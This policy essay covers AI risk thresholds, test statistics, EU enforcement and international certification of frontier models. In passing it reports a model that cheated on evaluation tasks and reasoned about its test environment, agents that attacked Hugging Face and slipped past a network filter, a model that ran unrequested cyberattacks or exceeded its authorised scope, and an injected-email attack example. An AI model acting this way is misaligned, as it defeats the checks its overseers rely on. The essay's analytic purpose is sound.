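Anthropic calls these marks signs of "notable capability" and does not use them as pass marks. It describes the two CB-2 tests as early indicators that cannot settle the question alone. For CB-1, it acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident either way, but it applies the CB-1 safeguards because Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models that already had them. This is a form of safety margin, since the company acts before it has proof.

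The CB-2 decision was the opposite. Opus 5 exceeded the marks in both tests, but Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, partly because of a longer exercise. The company had asked models to plan a protein-design project in 24 hours with a budget of $10,000 and produce 30 designs that would bind to one protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, produced all 30. Opus 5 made two attempts and got stuck checking its own work, producing 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other.

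The exercise suggests that short tests can exaggerate how useful a model would be in a real laboratory. But it consisted of only three runs, and the two with Opus 5 used an early version of the model. It also showed only that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, which was itself close to the CB-2 threshold. In *Claude Fable 5*, a June system card, Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

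Anthropic had also recently reworded the threshold. The earlier text referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text requires a model to replace world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new CB-2 threshold seems harder to reach, and it appeared shortly before the company had to judge a model close to the line. Anthropic called the change a clarification, which may be fair, and it had clarified its threshold for AI research in April after readers found the wording unclear. Under a common standard, a developer would need someone else's agreement to make such a change.

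For its most capable models, Anthropic also asks experts to try using them for dangerous work. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made mistakes that non-experts did not notice. The company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with a similar conclusion about another recent model but criticised Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had also not disclosed any outside check of its conclusion.

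Anthropic has a wider margin in its test of whether a model could replace the company's researchers. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company expects a model that could replace them to score 85 per cent. With a gap that large, a few faulty questions would not change the result.

### Who could set a common limit

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments said they intended to identify thresholds for severe AI risks, and 16 companies promised to define their own. When Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper that year, three companies had published capability thresholds, but regulators had not yet used any.

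Standards bodies have mostly given general guidance. ISO and IEC published advice on setting limits for business risks in 2018 and 2019, before today's frontier models existed. NIST, the American standards agency, recommended in 2023 that AI companies define their "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues found little in its guidance on how to do so. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to take measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk. The European standards bodies could turn that requirement into figures.

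Safety institutes are better placed because they have working tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped the security company Gray Swan create a benchmark for hidden instructions. An attacker might hide text in an email that tells an AI agent to forward the user's private messages. Given 15 attempts, attackers had a 7.1 per cent chance of success against Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 per cent against Opus 5.5.

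Anthropic released both models. A regulator might accept both rates, only the lower one or neither. Testers can measure the difference between 7.1 and 1.0 per cent, but not how much risk people should have to accept. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds.

### How many test runs are enough

Whoever sets the pass mark must also decide how often to run the test, because a model that never fails in testing may still fail later. Suppose that a model has a probability p of doing something forbidden in each run. The probability of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on p, testers look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

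(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate, p, is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 6 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

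In the hospital example, the limit was a break-in rate of 4 per cent. Confirming that the model meets it would take about 75 attempts with no break-ins, so fifty networks are too few even if the model gets into none of them. If it gets into two of the fifty, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent.

A pass mark of two out of fifty would therefore pass some models that exceed the limit and fail some that are within it. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent, well over the limit, would pass about one time in nine. If the company ran the test six times on new networks and published only the best result, as in the earlier audit example, that model would have about an even chance of appearing to pass. A model with a true rate of 3 per cent, within the limit, would fail about one time in five.

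Some important real tests have even fewer runs. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 7 to 65 per cent, so nobody could have told from these runs whether the model exceeded a legal limit of 20 per cent, or even 50.

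A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts the following month. AISI took this as a sign that a model can improve considerably without a new release. But that result is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent, so the apparent doubling could be chance. The new version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, and that is better evidence of improvement.

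These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is often untrue. In one test of whether attackers could hijack Claude Fable 5.1, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, compared with five for Opus 5. Anthropic rightly attributed the difference to noise. But the attempts covered only 14 situations, with 200 tries at each, so they are good evidence of how the model responds in those situations and much weaker evidence of how it would respond in others.

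Testing alone cannot confirm the very low failure rates that other industries demand. An aircraft maker would have to test for three billion flight-hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years, to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. Engineers therefore also have to analyse the design and show why a failure is unlikely. AI developers cannot yet do this convincingly because they poorly understand why their models fail.

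### One model with three scores

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but does not settle disagreements over what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR used software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

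METR calculated the result in three ways. The last column compares each with an invented legal limit of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval | With a limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Passes |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fails |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Fails |

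There is a case for each method. METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that copies the answer has not completed the task. But this understates the model's ability if it could have completed the task honestly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming that the model could or couldn't have done so, but it left METR without any data for several of the longest tasks. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for a skill the test was not designed to measure, though a regulator might worry about that skill too.

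If there had been a 24-hour limit, OpenAI would have argued for the first method and its critics for the third, even if they agreed on what the model did in every run. Even the first result does not prove that the model is within the limit, because its interval extends to 40 hours. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers might start with different data.

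METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This may well be right. But if the law had made a release depend on that judgement, a company that disagreed could have challenged it in court as one expert opinion among several.

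### Flawed and outdated tests

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. OpenAI audited two well-known tests of programming ability in 2026. It uses results of this kind when making safety decisions, although neither test measures danger directly.

The first, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, all of which experts had already checked. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. One problem, for example, could be solved only by giving a piece of code a particular name that was not in the instructions. This percentage does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI had chosen difficult problems, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, were faulty.

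Many of the answers were also public. OpenAI found that its own model and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which must have been in their training data. Higher scores could therefore result from memorization rather than greater skill.

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher found that 27.4 per cent were broken, and a team of engineers found 34.1 per cent. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. If a legislature had followed OpenAI's advice in February and written SWE-Bench Pro into law, the law would have relied on a discredited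 test by July.

Adding a fixed number of points can't correct a SWE-Bench Pro score, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks although roughly 30 per cent are broken, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, and that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for that reason.

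Even a well-made test can quickly become too easy. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Once most new models score near the top of a test, it can no longer show which of them is more capable. AISI had a similar problem with its two network simulations when Mythos Preview completed one in April 2026 and both in May.

The test conditions also affect the result. AISI's simulated networks had no defences, and the model started with access to them, so its success does not show that it could break into a well-protected company. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), documents the testers' hardware because hardware can change coding scores.

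The time and computing power given to a model are especially important in safety tests. The review of Mythos 5.1 estimated that the human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the comparison may have underestimated the model. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has little incentive to find out what the model could do with more resources.

Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR also warned that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could then no longer assume that a model with a better score is safer.

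### Making the scores more reliable

Testers can keep their questions secret so that models are not trained on the answers. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, and the RNA test that Anthropic uses is based on unpublished sequences. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. A safety institute could keep a test secret from developers, let a few independent experts check it, and replace the questions regularly.

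Regulators can also set the rules in advance, like the auditor in the earlier example. They would specify the number of runs, the time and computing power allowed, how to treat cheating and what to do if a question proves faulty. Such rules would have prevented anyone from choosing among METR's three figures afterwards, but they would not have made the reported figure more accurate.

The rules could also apply the limit to the upper end of the interval instead of the best estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have failed a 24-hour limit even by METR's usual method. This change would give developers a reason to pay for more thorough tests, because more data usually narrows the interval. It would also delay some safe models until developers had enough data.

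Using several tests makes it less likely that one faulty test decides the outcome, but regulators need a rule for combining the results. If any one result can trigger new safeguards, false alarms become more common. With five independent tests that each wrongly flag a safe model 5 per cent of the time, at least one would wrongly flag it about 23 per cent of the time. If experts can weigh all the results freely, they can correct for a bad test, but they can also explain away a worrying result. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these happened in Anthropic's decision on Opus 5 and CB-2.

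Some of the most useful evidence comes from real incidents rather than tests. METR was partly reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had monitored the model's use inside the company, found incidents of misbehaviour and shared them. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and minor harm, which would improve the estimates behind risk thresholds. The hospital limit, for example, depended on a guess of five attacks a year. If hospitals had to report attempted break-ins, the analysts could replace that guess with a count and adjust the pass mark.

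## What happens when a model, company or country fails

A failed test has no effect on a developer until someone acts on the result. Responses range from publishing the failure to stopping the developer from training more models. Harsher responses generally call for stronger evidence, because a mistake harms the developer more and the developer will contest the decision harder.

### From publication to a halt

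The last column of the table gives the evidence each decision would logically need, which is not always what a statute specifies.

| Consequence | Who could impose it | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the failure | The developer, a regulator, or an evaluator whose contract allows it | A sound result, and which model produced it |
| Required fixes | European Commission | A specific fault or breach that the fix would address |
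| Limited release | The developer or the European Commission | That the model is too dangerous for general use but not for selected users |
| Fine | European Commission; a court in Illinois | A breach of a written duty |
| Withdrawal from the market | European Commission | A danger that milder steps would not remove |
| Halt to training | The developer; a licensing authority, if states created one | A danger that exists before release |

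In the earlier example, a model got into seven of the fifty practice networks. The testers have enough evidence to publish that result once they have confirmed which model they tested. A fine is harder to justify, because a developer whose own framework allows a model to get into forty may have broken no rule. To withdraw the model, a regulator would also have to explain why filtering cyberattack requests would not be enough.

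The result is least useful for deciding whether to halt training, because it measures what customers could do with a finished model. An unfinished model's escape from its test environment would be better evidence. Even with that evidence, none of the frontier AI laws in Illinois, California, New York or the EU appears to let officials stop a training run directly.

### Deciding the response before the test

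When a model fails a test, the company has customers waiting and a strong incentive to argue that the test was unfair. If-then commitments are meant to prevent that argument by fixing the response in advance. Karnofsky (2024) gives their form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with deployment delayed if the mitigations are not ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing development unnecessarily. A developer whose models never reach X does not have to add the mitigations.

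A company might commit to offering a model only to vetted security firms if the model breaks into more than two of the practice networks. It would widen access once the model breaks into two or fewer in a new test on networks it has never seen. The commitment should also name who runs the test and who may change the wording. Without those two clauses, the company could get out of the commitment whenever it wanted.

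*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if a model seemed to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. The post argues that models have now done these things, or come close, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made those commitments, and a trigger as loose as "seems deceptive" could catch harmless behaviour. But the exercise is a fair warning that people can get used to a danger by the time it arrives. A precise trigger would help, provided the company cannot quietly change it.

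### What the European Commission can do, and what it has done

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers to respond. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office can also request technical documents and demand corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

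The percentage-based fine exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far above the $3 million maximum for a repeated violation in Illinois. If that developer earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a ban from the EU market would cost it about €14 million in revenue a day, and the loss would exceed the fine in just over six weeks. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system may hurt more than a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

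Binding powers also change the terms on which officials get access to a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI approached the European Commission on its own initiative, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were going more slowly after four or five meetings. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the new powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

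A case can begin with a tip from an insider, who may stay anonymous, or with a complaint from a company that builds products on someone else's model. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, so a hospital attacked by an AI agent could not use it to allege that the developer had broken them.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some of the requests concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Developers risk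 a fine for incomplete or misleading replies, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

The summer's break-ins are a harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about them before they became public, according to Foo (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission counts loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks its rules address. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it does not, the Commission could not punish a developer for the escape itself, even if it could punish the developer for the flaw that the escape exposed in its product.

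In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November it was still gathering information and had apparently not fined any developer or ordered one off the market over the incidents.

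Several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' declarations on matters such as computing use. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, but Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission also has a political reason for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

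### The pauses of 2026

The developers themselves made most of the known decisions to stop work in 2026. After tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

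On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it gave no one else the right to make that decision.

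OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-6 Astra with limits. On 1 September it named the model its first to reach "Critical" for cyber risk, the level above "High". Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is close to an if-then commitment in practice, and it relies heavily on the model's filters. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version with the filters off, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

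OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

In February, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. Against this, it can be argued that companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is exactly when the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge. Even without the pledge,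 Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in August and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes give up time or revenue for safety. They are much weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough. OpenAI paused training after its agents had already got out, and it set the scope and length of the pauses itself. Outsiders know only about the pauses companies announced, and cannot count the times a company had reason to stop but carried on. The threat of regulation may also explain some of the restraint, since the Commission's new powers took effect in the middle of the same summer.

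These pauses also can't show how a binding rule would have worked. A regulator might have insisted on a longer halt, or checked the new safeguards before training resumed. But a company that faces a penalty for every escape has a reason to look less hard for escapes, or to report them late. Legislators could reduce that problem by punishing concealment more severely than the escape itself. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge does support common rules, because a company that stops won't fall behind if its rivals must stop under the same conditions. A national law can provide that assurance only for rivals in the same country.

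### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending such rules across borders through jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would certify that a country's laws and regulators meet an agreed minimum, and leave those regulators to judge the companies.

The founding states would first agree on the standards and write them into national law. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, each state would license frontier models above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company or project. A regulator could then stop a training run by refusing or revoking a licence. Current frontier AI laws do not give regulators this power.

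The organisation would check both the law and whether the state enforces it, but would leave penalties to member states. These states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them.

The organisation could also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Under most treaties, governments have to find the political will to punish an offender, and each would rather leave that to others. Here punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act to stop it. But states would be slower to join a stricter agreement, and Trager and colleagues warn that if one key market left, others could follow in turn.

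National regulators would inspect companies in their own countries, so a Chinese or American developer would not have to show its models to foreign inspectors. However, other governments would have to trust those regulators. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

International trade law would probably allow the restrictions, because it lets governments limit trade to protect life, health or essential security as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Defining the banned products would be harder. Programmers now use AI models to write much ordinary software, so a ban on every product with uncertified AI somewhere in its supply chain could cover cars and washing machines. The rule would have to be narrower, perhaps covering only direct access to a frontier model.

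The plan also has a large exemption for systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, as Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. A government could therefore shield a project from the rules by moving it into the defence ministry.

No such organisation exists yet. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the groups that wrote to EU leaders asked them to support it.

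### How aviation and finance treat countries that fall short

This plan is modeled on civil aviation. ICAO audits how states supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but other governments decide how to respond to poor results. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment and puts countries into two categories. A country falls into the lower category if, for example, it lacks the necessary laws or its aviation authority lacks expertise, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. The United States can then bar that country's airlines.

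Country-wide bans can be harsh on individual companies. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Air Safety List* (2025) bans every airline that the Afghan authorities have certified, so a careful airline there loses access to the UK along with careless ones. A careful AI developer in an uncertified country would have the same problem, which might lead it to lobby its government for better regulation.

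Countries can also get help with aviation oversight. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff in training officials there. Ho and colleagues expect similar support to matter in AI if countries with weak regulation one day lose access to powerful models.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, relies more on reputation. It puts countries with weaknesses on a "grey list" and monitors their progress. It does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries, but it can urge members to apply them to countries on the "black list". In June 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, and the grey list had 22 entries, including Bulgaria, Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam, according to Prabhu Bank's *Black List (High-Risk Jurisdictions) and Grey List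 (Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring)* (2026).

Listing seems to push governments to reform. Between 2007 and early 2023, FATF publicly listed 98 countries, and 72 of them made the reforms needed to get off the list, according to Sovereign Group's *The FATF and EU black and grey lists* (2023). Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They caution that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so better laws may not have meant less crime.

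Neither example shows whether a great power could be held to the rules, which is the case that matters most for AI. FATF's 40 member jurisdictions decide on listings by consensus, according to Uganda's financial intelligence agency (FIA Uganda, 2025). The United States and China are both members, so either could block its own listing. Trager and colleagues also note that the great powers broadly agree on what they want from aviation safety but agree much less on AI.

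### A large state that refuses

Suppose that a large country stays out. Its AI companies sell €10 billion of services a year to the certified states, and meeting the standards would cost them €2 billion. If every member enforces the import ban, refusing costs five times as much as complying. If members that account for half of those sales drop out, the ban still costs more than compliance. It stops working once the remaining members account for less than a fifth. Two or three big markets might make up most of the sales, so a few exits could be enough. (All the figures are invented, and a government that sees a military advantage in looser rules may accept a loss anyway.)

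China already has limited access to advanced chips, so threatening it with an export ban would add little pressure. Offering chips in return for good regulation could be a stronger incentive. But Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary, not sufficient, for such exports, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. China might therefore reform its regulation and pass the assessment without getting the chips.

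If the United States refused, the other members would have to give up ChatGPT and Claude or abandon their own rule. Most would probably look for an exemption, particularly if Washington threatened tariffs. They would have some leverage if the Netherlands and Taiwan were members, since the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Using that leverage against the United States would be a far bigger step than grounding a small country's airlines.

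One compromise would let individual companies qualify. An American developer could accept direct monitoring by the organisation in return for access to the certified markets, even if its government had refused to join. Trager and colleagues mention this possibility but expect it to be controversial, because it would apply rules outside the territory of the states that made them. It would also give governments less reason to seek their own certification.

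### Models that nobody can recall

Withdrawal from the market works only while the developer controls the model. OpenAI, for example, can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can have the official download page taken down and ban companies from selling products that use the model, but copies on private computers will keep working. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more people can use a copy than could have built the original.

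Trade restrictions don't help much either, because a download involves no shipment for customs officers to stop. A fine can still deter the developer from doing the same again, but it has no effect on the model already released.

The decision to publish an open-weight model is the last point at which a sanction can prevent harm, so an if-then commitment would have to apply before publication and cover the model with its safeguards removed. Suppose a model breaks into two of the fifty networks with its safeguards on, and seven after someone has removed them by further training. It would pass as a hosted service, where the developer can keep the safeguards in place, but it should fail as an open-weight model, because any competent user could remove them.

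The limit itself should probably be stricter too for models with public weights. A developer who discovers a dangerous fault in a hosted model after a month can withdraw it that day, but if the weights are public and the model stays useful for two years, the exposure lasts 24 times as long. A developer could narrow this gap by offering the model as a service for some months and publishing the weights only if no serious misuse came to light. That would delay people with good reasons to want the weights, including researchers who study how models work.

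Certification could make these checks compulsory. Trager and colleagues propose making a company's licence depend partly on following rules for sharing models. But a developer in a country that refused to join the scheme could publish a model's weights without a licence, and users in certified countries could download them within hours. Certified countries would then have to rely on their own defences, such as fixing the software flaws the model can exploit.

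## Whether to act before harm is visible

A government can stop an open-weight model only before its release, when nobody knows how much harm it will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

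The UN's scientific panel and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which proof of harm may come too late to act on. The report adds that acting too early is also risky, because governments may entrench measures that don't work.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Early rules are worth their cost if

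p × D × (e − w) > C

Here p is the chance of severe harm if governments do nothing, D is the damage it would cause, and C is the cost of the early rules. Early rules would avert a share e of the damage. Governments that waited for a first warning and then acted would avert a share w. The benefit of acting early therefore depends on e − w, because governments that waited would still avert some of the damage.

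In an example with invented figures, a harm would cause $1,000 billion of damage. Early rules would cost $4 billion and avert half the damage, while a later response would avert 30 per cent. If the harm would otherwise occur, acting early saves an extra 20 per cent of the damage, or $200 billion. The expected saving therefore exceeds the cost of the rules if the chance of harm is above 4 ÷ 200, or 2 per cent. If the later response would avert 45 per cent, the extra saving falls to $50 billion and the break-even chance rises to 8 per cent.

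| Share averted by acting after a warning (w) | Break-even chance if rules cost $4 billion | Break-even chance if rules cost $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.45 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.50 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Two officials who both put the chance of severe harm at 5 per cent could still disagree about a $4 billion rule. If one thinks w is 0.30 and the other thinks it is 0.45, the first would act now and the second would wait. Much of the dispute comes from differences like this. People who favour waiting tend to expect clear warnings and expensive rules, while people who favour early action expect warnings to come late and think useful rules can be cheap.

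The value of w depends on how likely a timely warning is and how much of the damage governments would then avert. If the chance of a timely warning is 60 per cent and the response would avert half the damage, w is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the chance is 90 per cent, w is 0.45. The two officials may therefore agree about how well governments would respond and differ only about how likely a timely warning is.

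### What the calculation leaves out

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this sort of cost-benefit calculation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

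This is a serious objection to any single value of p. A break-even figure is easier to use, since an official only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 2 per cent. But that doesn't help much when one expert puts the chance at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. Officials can use the formula to work out what someone would have to believe to support a rule, but not to check whether that belief is right.

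Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can be sure whether a given policy would reduce the danger or increase it. For example, a licensing rule might leave the market to a few companies whose models share the same flaw, and e could then be lower than w or even negative. But governments that act early can still respond to a later warning, so e should include whatever they add afterwards. Early rules therefore do worse than waiting only if they cause harm themselves or hinder the later response.

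The model also treats severe harm as one event of known size. Some people count the loss of all future generations as part of the damage from human extinction, which makes D so large that almost any chance of extinction would justify almost any rule. A single figure for C also doesn't show who bears the burden, or how much weight to give a restriction on what people may build and publish.

### Damage and rules can both be permanent

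The most intuitive argument for acting early is that a government that wrongly delays a model for six months can still allow its release afterward, but nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic. This argument assumes that governments will notice their mistake and correct it.

Rules can be hard to remove. An agency set up to enforce a law may resist its repeal, as may consultants who sell advice on it and large companies that have already paid to comply and don't mind if smaller rivals have to do the same. The two cost columns in the table can illustrate the effect. A rule that costs $1 billion a year and expires after four years costs $4 billion. If it stops being useful after the fourth year but stays in force for twenty, it costs $20 billion, and the break-even chance with w at 0.30 rises from 2 to 10 per cent.

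Bad rules don't always last, however. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against such rules by recalling that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions.

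Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. An expiry date, like the three-year limit on audits in the draft Great American AI Act, makes a rule easier to correct. A treaty that every member must agree to amend would be hard to correct, and so would a decision to publish the weights of a model that nobody has tested properly.

### The case for waiting

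Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much, and about as slowly, as electricity or the internet did. A better AI model has little effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around them. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI's effects take decades to spread, governments will see many small failures before a large one and will have time to respond, so w would be high in the model.

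They also doubt that anyone can identify the main risks before people use a system. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A regulator relying on those tests could have approved the tool without discovering how poorly it worked in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on information that would come too late to be useful.

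A legislature that acts early may also regulate the wrong thing. If it declares all AI in insurance "high-risk", the same duties will apply to a program that decides claims and one that reads scanned forms. A law that distinguishes only between "fully automated" decisions and all others gives companies little reason to develop better forms of supervision in between. Narayanan and Kapoor still want AI regulated, but by rules that leave room for uses nobody has thought of yet.

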